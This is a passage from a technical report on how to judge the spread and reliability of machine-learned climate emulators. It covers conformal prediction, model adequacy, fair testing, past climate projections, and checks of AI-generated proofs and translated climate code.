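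By this measure, the learned models had slightly too little spread in monthly land temperature, while the physics-based models had too much, by a wider margin. The learned models had an advantage because they were trained on ERA5. The ranking reversed for yearly averages, which matter more for most projections. If we divide an ensemble's distribution into ten equally likely bins, each should contain 10 per cent of the ERA5 values. For yearly land temperature, the bins were typically off by 2.3 percentage points in the learned ensemble and by only 0.2 in the physics-based one. The weak warming in some of the learned models probably contributed to their poor result.

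The learned models also produced milder extremes. The 99th percentile of monthly land temperature was more than 1 kelvin higher in the physics-based ensemble, and Landsberg and colleagues attribute 86 per cent of that gap to forced variability, mainly a stronger seasonal cycle. The true value probably lies between the two, since the physics-based ensemble is too wide and the learned one too narrow. The learned models therefore probably underestimate the risk of extreme heat.

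### Why another study found more disagreement

*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* seems to contradict these results. It measures spread as the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of all runs. For land warming between 1981 and 2014, the range was −0.28 to 1.18 kelvin in the learned models and 0.63 to 1.06 kelvin in the physics-based ones. The learned models' range was therefore more than three times as wide. Across the paper's measures of temperature and moisture trends, it was 2 to 6 times as wide.

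This is partly because the two studies cover different models. The Chicago group included cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, and MD-1.5 cooled the land slightly. Even without MD-1.5, the range is 0.26 to 1.24 kelvin, more than twice as wide as that of the physics-based models.

The main reason is that the studies measure different things. Landsberg and colleagues subtract each model's average over time at every place before comparing the models. This stops a constant bias from counting as disagreement, which is sensible for the historical period, when one of the physics-based models was 2.8 kelvin too warm on average and another 0.9 kelvin too cold. In a warming test, however, users care about the change in the average. If one model warms the land by 3 kelvin and another cools it by 1, subtracting each warm run's own average removes this 4 kelvin difference.

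The paper describes no separate procedure for the warm runs. If the researchers treated them the same way, the figure of 1.42 leaves out all disagreement about average warming. It would reflect only how the models differ in the seasons and in their response to year-to-year changes in sea temperature, and their real disagreement about a warmer climate would be larger.

Subtracting each model's average leaves its historical trend in place, but trends add little to a monthly variance. If a model's land warms steadily by b kelvin over the period, its temperature rises from b/2 below its average to b/2 above it. Differences in b between models then add Var(b)/12 to model uncertainty. If b is normally distributed, a range of −0.28 to 1.18 corresponds to a Var(b) of about 0.2, which adds less than 0.02 to a total of 0.73. Local trends vary more between models than the trend averaged over all land,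 but seasonal differences still account for most of the model uncertainty. The learned models all learned the seasonal cycle from ERA5 and largely agree on it, whereas each physics-based model produces its own.

The spread of the trends is the more relevant result for a decision about 2080, but users should not treat it as an error bar for land warming. Its lower end comes from models that also failed to simulate land warming when the sea warmed. Users should discard those models before working out a range.

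The two kinds of model also disagree for different reasons. Physics-based models differ in how their developers represent processes such as clouds, so their spread partly reflects gaps in scientific knowledge. Learned models trained on the same data differ in network design and in random variation during training. ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen share much of their network, yet their trends in the tropical upper air differed by more than the whole range of the physics-based models. Much of that difference came from the abrupt jumps in their simulations, which are unrelated to uncertainty about the real climate.

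### Agreement on a wrong answer

A simple identity shows what spread can and cannot reveal. For any predictions x with average m, and an outcome y,

(m − y)² = average of (x − y)² − average of (x − m)².

The last term is the spread. It measures how much lower the average prediction's squared error is than a typical member's, but sets no limit on the error that remains. Suppose two models predict 2.0 and 2.2 kelvin of warming and the actual warming is 3. Their squared errors average 0.82, and the spread is 0.01. The average prediction therefore has a squared error of 0.81, which is only slightly lower.

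Something similar happened in AIMIP. Landsberg and colleagues list each model's average error in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, about halfway up the atmosphere. A model places this surface too low when the air below it is too cold. In the training period, the errors of seven learned models averaged −1.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 3.1. In 2015–2024, the average error grew to −8.2 metres while the standard deviation shrank to 2.6. All seven models placed the pressure surface too low, and all seven were also too cold near the Earth's surface.

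A user without observations for that decade would have seen the models agree slightly more closely and had no warning that the error had grown more than fivefold. A range of two standard deviations around the learned models' average would have missed the true value. The physics-based models had a larger average error in 1979–2014, −13.0 metres, but their standard deviation was 22.2 metres, so a range of two standard deviations around their average would have included the true value.

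The learned models probably made the same error because they were trained on the same cooler decades, without information about carbon dioxide. Networks of very different design were biased towards the same past climate, as with the cold biases that Landsberg and Barnes found.

Weather forecasts give a rough idea of how much error learned models share. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten learned weather models from 30 starting dates. They estimate that about 50 per cent of the variance of the errors was common to the models after one day and about 60 per cent after five. If a share s of the error variance is common, averaging N models leaves a fraction

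s + (1 − s)/N

of it. With s = 0.6 and ten models, 64 per cent remains, compared with 10 per cent if the errors were independent. Even an unlimited number of models could not reduce it below 60 per cent.

Shared training data cannot explain all of the error the models have in common. The forecasts started from the same ERA5 maps, so they had the same initial errors, and no model can predict the chaotic part of the weather that follows. Even networks trained on entirely different data would therefore share some errors. The figure also comes from weather forecasts, and the share could be higher or lower for predictions of the response to warming.

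Faults in ERA5 are another possible source of shared error. Henn and colleagues trained and scored the AIMIP models on ERA5, so any fault the models copied from it would count as accuracy. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault over Ethiopia. At 6:00 UTC on about 7 per cent of days in 2014–2016, ERA5 was wrong by up to 5 kelvin across an area about 1,000 kilometres wide. The software that produces ERA5 had combined temperature reports from one time of day with a forecast for another.

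GraphCast mostly did not reproduce the error, although the error made its forecasts for the region slightly worse. An occasional fault like this conflicts with the rest of the training data, so it can have little effect on what a network learns. A fault present every day would be much harder to detect because the network would have no correct examples to learn from.

ERA5 comes with an ensemble of ten reconstructions, meant to indicate how uncertain ERA5 is. In Addis Ababa, the spread of this ensemble was about 0.51 kelvin in the tenth of cases with the largest errors and about 0.45 kelvin in the others. The typical error in that tenth was 3.0 kelvin, estimated from the difference between ERA5 and GraphCast. The ensemble mostly represents random errors, so its spread only weakly indicated a systematic one.

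### Many runs, or many copies, of one network

Learned models take so little compute to run that a user can easily produce a thousand simulations with one of them. These simulations give a precise estimate of the model's internal variability and forced response, but the user cannot tell from them whether the response is right. If ACE2.1 cools the land when the sea warms, a thousand runs will only give a more precise estimate of that false cooling.

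Training the same design again from different random weights tests a little more, because it includes the randomness of training. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes two versions of a successor to ACE2, each trained four times. Within each version, the four copies' historical simulations were visually indistinguishable, and all eight copies ran for 1,000 years without drifting. This is good evidence that the training method is reliable. But the copies share their data, design and training goal, so they could all have the same bias.

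In a new climate, even the size of the ensemble spread may be a poor guide to accuracy. Subel and Zanna tested an ocean emulator on the mid-Holocene climate, using versions saved at different stages of training. The spread varied between versions but was unrelated to how well each one reproduced the correct response. The pattern also changed when they repeated the training with different random weights.

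### Whether networks disagree more when they are wrong

Other experiments are more encouraging. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained 100 networks to predict El Niño up to two years ahead, using a physics-based model's simulations of 1850–1949. They tested the networks on simulated years up to 2098. Errors grew during the 21st century, and from about 2040 the networks also disagreed more. Errors and disagreement both increased less in a second set of 100 networks, trained on simulations that included future years.

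Each network also gave probabilities for its own predictions. For predictions more than about ten months ahead, the networks became slightly more confident even though their errors grew. Disagreement between networks was therefore a better warning than the confidence of any one of them.

But disagreement did not show how large the errors were. It rose by similar amounts whatever state the Pacific was in when the forecast started, while accuracy fell most for forecasts that started during La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño. McAfee and Barnes also point out that disagreement cannot detect a change in the relation between inputs and outputs if the inputs still resemble the training data, because all the networks would apply the same outdated relation.

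An uncertainty measure can work for one process and fail for another. *Data Imbalance, Uncertainty Quantification, and Generalization via Transfer Learning in Data-driven Parameterizations* (2023) tested three uncertainty methods on networks that estimate the effect of atmospheric waves too small for a climate model's grid. In the present climate, all three gave larger uncertainties where errors were larger. In a warmer climate, this still held for waves produced by weather fronts. For waves produced by convection, two of the methods were "confidently wrong", meaning that errors grew considerably without a matching increase in uncertainty.

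Results from image recognition are also mixed. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that ensembles gave the most reliable probabilities on unfamiliar images if the researchers built the networks on large pretrained models and corrected each network's confidence before combining them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added increasingly severe cloud to satellite images. For one pretrained network, an ensemble reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.026 under moderate cloud but increased it by 0.027 under the most severe cloud. An ensemble that helps under a moderate shift may therefore not help under a larger one.

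### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's past errors into a range that contains the outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. Suppose an emulator has predicted the temperature of nine years outside its training data, and its largest error was 0.5 kelvin. The range for a tenth year is the prediction plus or minus 0.5 kelvin. If each of the ten years is equally likely to have the largest error, the new year has a one in ten chance of having it, so the range contains the true temperature at least 90 per cent of the time. The method works for any model because a bad model gets a wide range.

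The calculation assumes the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. A year in the 2080s is not exchangeable with 2015–2024 because it will be warmer. The emulator's error will probably be larger, so the chance that it exceeds all nine earlier errors could be far more than one in ten.

*Robust Validation* (2020) warns that coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within the range, "can quickly collapse" when this assumption fails. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) provides a medical example. It applied conformal prediction, with a 90 per cent coverage target, to five models that diagnose chronic kidney disease. Four of the five met the target on patients from the original data set, but coverage was between 21 and 25 per cent for all five on a small demonstration sample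 from a different database. The two groups of patients may differ more than two climates do, so coverage for climate models would not necessarily fall as far.

Statisticians have developed versions of the method for changing conditions. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives each past case the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the inputs x under the old and new conditions. If days at 35 degrees will be three times as common, errors on such days count three times as much. This requires the relation between inputs and outputs to stay the same. It also requires past examples of the new conditions. If no day in the record reached 45 degrees, there is no error to give more weight to. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) presents a method for gradual drift that kept coverage close to 90 per cent in a case where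 the standard method fell far below it. But a method of this kind still learns from past errors, and cannot make up for a large change that those errors do not reflect.

Another version corrects itself as outcomes arrive. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, applied it to forecasts from GenCast, NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS. The models' own 90 per cent ranges were mostly too narrow, particularly for extremes. The researchers therefore widened each range by an amount c at both ends and updated c after every outcome:

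new c = old c + η(miss − 0.1).

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, and η sets the step size. A miss raises c by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so c settles where there is one miss for every nine hits. Average coverage came within 1 percentage point of the target in a few days. The guarantee does not apply to extremes on their own, and coverage of extreme rain improved only slightly.

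This version needs a steady supply of outcomes, though it does not need exchangeability. Weather forecasts provide an outcome every day, but collecting even ten outcomes for a 30-year climate average would take 300 years. A larger ensemble cannot replace those outcomes because, as Asch and colleagues note, even an unlimited number of members would leave the errors in the model's structure.

Perfect-model experiments can test a projected climate range, but only against simulated outcomes. Immorlano and colleagues ran such a test with MIROC6 and found that their range was too narrow. These tests are worthwhile because a range that fails to cover simulated futures is unlikely to be wide enough for the real one.

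### How much weight to give agreement

A wide spread in predictions is a warning. If models that all match the historical record disagree about whether the land warms or cools, that record is not enough to show which are right, and neither is averaging their predictions. The next step is to find out which models fail the other checks.

Narrow spread is evidence only so far as the members could have erred independently. A user therefore needs to know what differed between them.

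| What differs between members | Errors that the spread can reveal | Errors that it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weather | Chance variation | Everything wrong with the model |
| Random weights at the start of training | Luck in training | Errors due to the design or the data |
| Network design | Weaknesses of one design | Errors due to the shared data |
| Training data, or learned and physics-based models | Faults of one data set or approach | Errors common to all of them |

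Some of AIMIP's eight entries are closely related models, and all eight were trained on ERA5, so their agreement should count for much less than agreement among eight independent models. Agreement between an emulator trained on ERA5 and physics-based models whose land warming has a known cause should count for more, because the two kinds of model are less likely to make the same mistake.

Learned and physics-based models can agree and still both be wrong. On the Chicago group's index of summer wind trends over Europe, the learned models ranged from −0.91 to 2.22 metres per second and the physics-based ones from −0.96 to 1.81. The trend in ERA5 was 3.70, above every run of every model. Earlier studies suggest that physics-based models respond too weakly to aerosols, but the learned models had the full trend in their training data, and nobody has yet explained why they missed it too.

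## Keeping a verification record and deciding what a model may be used for

The checks so far usually give mixed results. NeuralGCM's land warming is plausible when the sea is 2 kelvin warmer, but not when it is 4 kelvin warmer. In ACE2, the land warms for the wrong reason, but the summer winds over Europe have roughly the right cause. Someone still has to decide whether to use the model, and the word "verification" can confuse that decision because it has two meanings. Weather services use it for the routine scoring of forecasts against what happened, but in everyday English it means establishing that something is true, which no test can do for a climate model.

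### What a successful test can establish

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, because such systems are open, meaning that things the model leaves out can affect the outcome. Its example is a person who says she will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains tomorrow. It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false. Similarly, a sound climate projection could turn out wrong because of a large volcanic eruption.

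If she is at home, it does not follow that it is raining, because she may have decided to work on the paper in fine weather. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. People make the same mistake when they conclude that a model is correct because it matches the observations, as a correct model would. Another model might match them equally well, or two errors might cancel out. Oreskes and her co-authors prefer to say that a match "confirms" a model. It makes the model more credible, especially if there are many matches of different kinds, but never proves it correct. They cite a review of five groundwater models used for prediction, none of which predicted the future accurately.

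The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, thinks that even "confirmed" is misleading. Modellers know from the start that a model is false in places, because they simplified it on purpose, so there is little point in collecting support for its truth. A user who believes that tests have confirmed the whole model may also trust output that nobody has tested. Parker would test a narrower hypothesis, that the model is adequate for a particular purpose, meaning that people who use it in a given way and in given circumstances are very likely to achieve their goal.

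Whether a model is adequate therefore depends on who uses it and how, as well as on the model itself. A model that is 2 kelvin too cold in every climate may be adequate for estimating warming if the user subtracts its present temperature from its future temperature, but it is inadequate if the user reads the future temperature directly from the output.

Parker also distinguishes direct tests from indirect ones. A direct test tries the model on a sample of the uses of interest, such as predicting the output of a wind farm on many different days. An indirect test tries it on something else, and the evaluator then has to argue that the difference does not matter. She gives climate projection as an example of a use that nobody can test directly, because at most one of the emissions scenarios will ever happen.

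Her account does not explain how to combine the results. In a study she describes of water policy in the Rhine delta, researchers answered a series of questions about their model favourably and declared it adequate, but did not explain why those questions were enough. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, raises another difficulty, which is that adequacy for a purpose may not be a good way to evaluate data that one group produces and another uses. Her case comes from research on microbes, but developers who release an emulator to the public are in a similar position, because they cannot test it for every city or insurer that might download it. They could publish results for each variable and region so that users can check the ones that matter to them.

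For a decision, it is better to ask Parker's question, whether the model is adequate for its purpose, since nobody needs a model to be true in every respect. The logical point made by Oreskes and colleagues still applies, because "This model is adequate for projecting heat in 2060" is itself a hypothesis that good scores can support but not prove.

### Rules for a fair test

Evaluators should choose the tests, and decide what counts as failing them, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, developers can run many tests and report only those the model passes. If a useless model has a 10 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck, it has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of passing at least one of 20 independent tests.

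Withholding data prevents developers from fitting the model to the answers only if the data stay withheld. Oreskes and her co-authors describe hydrologists who tuned a model on half of their measurements and "verified" it on the other half. The model usually matched the second half poorly, so the hydrologists tuned it again using that half too. AIMIP kept 2015–2024 out of training, but ERA5 data for those years were already public, so the separation depended on developers choosing not to use them. A stricter test would use a physics-based model's simulation of a warmer climate, kept unreleased by an outside body.

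Developers should also report every copy they trained. Rucker and colleagues point out that the best version of a learned model often comes from a search over many settings, random seeds and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Picking the one with the lowest measured error makes it look more accurate than it is. Suppose ten copies all have a true error of 1.00 kelvin, and each measured error varies by chance around that value, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the ten will average about 0.85, but that copy's expected error on new data is still 1.00. Choosing the copy on one set of years and reporting its error on another removes this bias.

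Publishing only one copy of a model can also hide instability. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) tested hybrid climate models built from entries to a public competition. Most designs ran stably with little drift. But in one training setup, one copy of an otherwise stable design crashed in the middle of the fifth simulated year, which a reader would have missed if shown only the other copies or only the first four years.

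In *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024) want a trusted outside organisation to run regular comparisons of learned and physics-based models. They hope this will stop developers from reporting only the metrics on which their model does well. They acknowledge that developers may instead tune their models to the published tests, which they call "metric hacking". To prevent this, they would make every group report all of the metrics, because it is nearly impossible to optimise them all at once. This is a good solution for tests of physical behaviour but a weaker one for scores on the historical record, which a network can improve by memorising, as cBottle-1.3 did with the stratospheric winds.

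AIMIP's first evaluation was not independent in this sense, since every group that submitted a model has members who co-wrote the paper by Henn and colleagues. But the project asked for open weights and put all the output in a public archive, roughly 190 gigabytes for a typical model. A Chicago group that had not submitted a model used that output in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* and found cBottle's memorised winds and the abrupt jumps in ArchesWeather.

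Outsiders can also run tests that no developer has optimised for. Ullrich and colleagues started SFNO, a learned weather model, from an artificial atmosphere that did not vary with longitude. SFNO produced a plausible wave of developing storms, but the outlines of continents and mountains quickly appeared in its predictions because it had been trained only on the real Earth. This would matter for simulating another planet or the distant geological past, but much less for simulating 2080. They also propose disturbing the air at a single grid point and checking that the effect spreads no faster than sound. Physics-based models rarely need this test because their numerical methods already limit how far an effect can travel in one step.

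### Repeating a run on other hardware

Processors differ slightly in how they round numbers and in the order in which they add them. In a chaotic atmosphere, these differences grow into different weather within weeks, so a repeated run should be judged on its statistics, not on individual days. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) found a similar pattern with a language model run on two types of graphics processor. The outputs differed in about 58 per cent of cases, but all nine conclusions the researchers rechecked stayed the same.

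A run that drifts or crashes is a more serious problem. Zhang and Merlis had this trouble with the public version of NeuralGCM on Nvidia chips. A user who had read only the developers' results would not have expected it, because all 37 of the 20-year runs in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* stayed stable.

Such failures may also have causes other than hardware. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) reports on six 20-year runs of a public NeuralGCM version with a grid spacing of 1.4 degrees, all starting in January 1995. Only one reached the end without producing infinite or undefined numbers, and none passed monthly physical checks for more than four years. After the researchers edited the weights, all six runs reached the end and passed every check. The experiment did not compare processors,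 and the developers' runs had started in a different year, so the reason for the discrepancy is still unknown. Whatever the reason, users should test the released weights on the machine they plan to use, in a run at least as long as the planned simulation.

### What weather centres learn from daily scores

Weather centres have the best verification records for learned models. Once the date of a forecast has passed, a centre compares the forecast with station measurements and with its own analysis of the atmosphere. It averages the errors by region, season and lead time, and scores its physics-based model on the same dates so that both models are tested on the same weather. ECMWF has issued learned forecasts operationally alongside its traditional ones since 2025. William Collins told Tandon that such systems now compete with the world's leading physics-based models.

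This record tests weather forecasting directly but climate projection only indirectly, because each forecast starts from observations that already reflect the warming so far.

Retraining also keeps the test fairly easy. A centre can retrain its model on the latest data every year or two, so the weather it forecasts is never much warmer than the weather it was trained on. Retraining can't do this for projections of the 2050s, because there is no data from that decade yet.

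### How past climate projections turned out

Physics-based climate models do have a record of predicting future warming. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with observations up to 2017. They called a projection consistent if the 95 per cent range of its difference from the observations included zero. Ten were consistent, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

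To separate errors in a model from errors in its assumed emissions, the team divided the warming by the change in forcing and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF.

For example, 0.9 kelvin of warming under 1.85 extra watts gives 3.7 × 0.9/1.85 = 1.8 kelvin. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

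The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published in 1988. It projected about 54 per cent too much warming, but its forcing also rose 27 per cent faster than the real forcing. Since 1.54/1.27 is about 1.21, the model's warming per unit of forcing was still about 20 per cent too high. That error is within the uncertainty, so the projection counts as consistent even though it was not exact. The average skill score of the 17 projections was 0.69 both before and after the correction, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. Some of the four additional projections that passed after the correction therefore probably did so because the corrected comparison has wider uncertainty.

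The correction also exposed errors that had cancelled each other out. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the climate adjusts to a forcing immediately, which ignores how slowly the ocean warms and gives too much warming. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which gives too little. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection has one of the best raw scores, 0.91, but after the correction it scores only 0.41 and no longer counts as consistent.

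One of the four scorers, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that produced the 1988 projection. The scorers published their data and code, so anyone who doubts the result can repeat the analysis.

This record is good evidence that physics-based models can project global average temperature a few decades ahead. It does not cover local heat or rainfall, or projections made by learned models. It gives some reason to trust an emulator trained on a physics-based model, to the extent that tests show the two respond alike, but no reason to trust an emulator trained on ERA5.

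### What to archive now

Someone in 2045 will be able to score today's emulators in the same way only if the developers keep the necessary records. Hausfather and colleagues could include an early projection only if it had a publication date, temperatures for at least two future dates and the assumed carbon dioxide concentrations. They had to read some of the old forcings off printed graphs. Emulator developers can leave much better records by archiving the weights and code, every forcing they supplied, all the runs, and a stated range for each projected quantity.

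The sea temperatures are particularly important because most of these emulators simulate only the atmosphere. A projection for 2045 therefore depends on an ocean forecast from another model. If the emulator's land temperatures turn out wrong, the error may come from the ocean forecast. With the archived weights, a future evaluator can check this by rerunning the emulator with the sea temperatures that actually occurred.

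Dividing by the forcing makes little sense for emulators that do not take carbon dioxide as an input. The ratio of land warming to ocean warming could be used instead. In ERA5 this ratio was 2.78 for 1981–2014, and nearly all the learned and physics-based models in the Chicago group's study had lower ratios.

The weights must also stay frozen, because a retrained emulator is a new model with no record of its own. Building a useful record will take a long time. If global temperature varies by 0.1 kelvin from year to year around a steady trend, and the years are independent, the standard error of the trend is 0.11 kelvin per decade after ten years and 0.04 after twenty. With warming of about 0.2 kelvin per decade, ten years of data can hardly distinguish a good projection from one with no warming at all. Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis for a similar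 reason.

### Which uses have enough evidence

The evidence a user needs depends on how far the use goes beyond what someone can check.

| Use | Evidence it requires | Does the evidence exist in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra runs of a known physics-based model | Agreement with withheld runs of that model, including the extremes of interest | Yes, for several emulators and many variables |
| Seasonal forecasts | Scores over many seasons outside the training data, compared with physics-based forecasts, followed by a real-time record | In part; the real-time record is short |
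| Filling in scenarios between simulated ones | Agreement with a withheld scenario in which the forcings change in new proportions | Yes for carbon dioxide and sea temperature in a few emulators; not for all forcings together |
| Independent projection of an unseen climate | Correct responses to warmer seas and to each forcing, a plausible energy balance, and a record of earlier projections | No |

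When someone uses an emulator for extra runs or scenarios, they can settle doubts by running the physics-based model again. Gavin Schmidt counts both uses among the successes of emulation, along with tuning physics-based models and working out the causes of past changes.

Seasonal forecasts are harder to judge than weather forecasts because outcomes arrive slowly. By early 2025, a model trained on ERA5 up to 2014 had ten complete winters outside its training data. With ten independent winters, forecasts without any skill would show a correlation above 0.63 or below -0.63 about one time in twenty. Developers can get more cases by retraining the model several times with different decades left out, and real forecasts add one winter a year, so this gap should close, unlike the one in the last row.

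Ullrich and colleagues add tipping points, such as the collapse of an ocean current, to the list of possible uses. They call the role of learned models in this area "unclear" because such events lie far outside the training data, and they think the work may need physics-based models.

### A city plans for heat in 2060

Suppose a city in the US Southwest is building a hospital and wants to know how hot its hottest days will be around 2060. One supplier offers emulator A, trained on ERA5, and another offers emulator B, trained on a physics-based model's simulations of several climates, some warmer than the city expects by 2060. The table gives invented temperatures, in degrees Celsius, for the hottest day of an average year.

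| | Observed | Emulator A | Emulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 44.0 | 43.8 | 41.5 |
| 2060, as simulated | | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| Change | | +0.5 | +3.2 |
| Observed value plus change | | 44.5 | 47.2 |

Emulator A is more accurate today, with an error of 0.2 degrees compared with B's cold bias of 2.5 degrees. The two project similar temperatures for 2060 only because B's bias offsets most of the difference between their simulated changes. If the bias stays constant as the climate warms, the city can remove it by adding each simulated change to the observed temperature. The corrected projections then differ by 2.7 degrees, and the choice between the emulators depends on which change is more credible.

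The evidence favours B. Zhang and Merlis note that ACE2 warms the land more than the ocean when trained on a physics-based model's simulations of several climates, but not when trained on ERA5. Rucker and colleagues found that ACE2 and NeuralGCM also underestimated the past rise in extreme heat in the US Southwest. The city should not use A for the change unless its supplier can show that it passes the tests these models failed.

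Both models matched the observed rise in western Europe, so a city there would have one fewer reason to reject A. An emulator like ACE2 would still fail the freeze test.

B now needs its own checks. The supplier should compare B's hottest days near the city with those in a warm simulation withheld from training, because a good score for average temperature is little evidence of accuracy on extremes. The city should also ask whether the physics-based model behind B has reproduced the local rise in extreme heat so far. The published evidence on this is mixed. Physics-based models overestimated the rise in the US Midwest. For the Southwest, Rucker and colleagues report in their results section that the models matched the observed rise, but in their list of key points that the models missed it.

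Even a perfect copy of a physics-based model gives only that model's answer. Suppose other physics-based models project increases of between 2.0 and 4.5 degrees under the same emissions. Running B more often cannot narrow that range, so the hospital's designers should plan for 46.0 to 48.5 degrees and repeat the exercise for a second emissions scenario.

B is most useful for estimating rare heat. If the designers want the temperature that the city will exceed only once in 50 years, a 30-year simulation will probably contain one such event or none. Two thousand emulated years contain about 40, enough to estimate their frequency in B's climate to within roughly 16 per cent. If the city needs only the average change, it can use existing physics-based simulations instead.

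The city may also have legal reasons to keep a record of these checks. Oreskes and her co-authors cite a US case in which a federal appeals court faulted the government for using a model to set power-station emission limits without trying to determine how reliable the model was.

### Where climate scientists differ

Climate scientists disagree more about the future of learned models than about what they can do now. Doug McNeall of the Met Office told Tandon that one promising approach is to use AI to emulate or speed up physics-based models, instead of relying solely on models trained on data. He thinks this could make climate risk information much cheaper while keeping the physical understanding behind it. Gavin Schmidt is also positive about emulation and insists that physics-based models must continue. He is less impressed by hybrid models, which he says are developing more slowly than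 expected, partly because their learned components sometimes become unstable or give nonsensical results.

Ullrich and colleagues are more hopeful, and say learned models could be a "step-change" for climate science. They also say that scepticism about emulators outside their training data is justified, and that much work remains before anyone knows whether these models are credible for future projections. The Chicago group also sees great potential, but wants evidence that a model gets its answers for the right reasons.

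AIMIP's developers are the most ambitious. Henn and colleagues see the first phase as a step towards machine-learned atmosphere models coupled to machine-learned models of the ocean and sea ice. These coupled models could run the standard experiments required of physics-based climate models, including one in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples.

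## What carries over to overseeing AI-generated science

Climate emulators are one kind of AI system that produces scientific results faster than people can examine them. Others write proofs, translate scientific software, predict protein shapes and propose new materials. How much a user has to rely on indirect evidence depends on the kind of result. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, whereas nobody can yet check a projection for 2080, and most other results fall in between.

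### Proofs checked by a computer

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, points out that none of the three withdrawn papers did. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem that Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no mathematician can personally check every result they build on.

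Someone still has to find out what the code proves. The blog's author gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. This looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement and would reject any attempt to prove it. A misstatement that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because it could have a valid proof.

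Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the code covers only one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions needed to understand what it proves take up about 5,600 lines. A user must also run the code. Xena's author ran out of memory when checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. He has no reason to expect such checks to fail for OpenAI's papers, but nobody has done them yet for many of those papers. Even so, reading a few thousand lines of definitions is far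 easier than refereeing a proof many times as long.

### Code compared with an original

Most climate models are written in Fortran, an old programming language, and run on conventional processors. Gavin Schmidt notes that a few groups have spent years and millions of dollars translating theirs, while most could not afford to. In *FESOM2-JAX v1.0*, Koldunov, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate FESOM2, an ocean and sea-ice model, into Python code that runs on graphics processors.

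Because the original still exists, the team could give both versions the same inputs and compare the outputs. They split the model into small pieces, each about the size of one Fortran subroutine. Pieces that work on one point at a time had to match to about one part in 10¹⁵, the level of rounding error. Pieces that add up many numbers had to match to about one part in 10¹², because the new code adds them in a different order. Further tests ran several time steps in a row to check that each step passed the right information to the next.

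These tests used an intermediate translation into C as the reference, so an error in that translation could have gone unnoticed. The team therefore also compared the finished model with the Fortran original in a simulation of 1958 to 2019. The ocean is chaotic, so they compared averages instead of individual days. The two versions' average sea surface temperatures typically differed by 0.004 degrees from each other and by 0.61 degrees from observations.

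The long run was necessary because an earlier version of the translation leaked fresh water, and the leak showed up only as a slow drift in salinity over decades. The team had already tested each piece separately, so they concluded that the fault must lie where two pieces joined, and they located it by checking which conservation budget did not close. That reasoning worked here, but it depends on the separate tests having covered the conditions of the long run.

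These tests are strong evidence that the translation behaves like FESOM2, but they don't show whether FESOM2 itself is right. The evidence is weaker at high resolution, where the team has so far compared only the general character of the currents. An emulator of a physics-based model is in a similar position, except that it has no subroutines to match one by one.

### Protein structures predicted blind

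Protein structure predictions can be tested against experimental results that the predictors have not seen. In the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994, the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not published, or will soon determine. Entrants receive each protein's sequence of amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and submit a predicted shape. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

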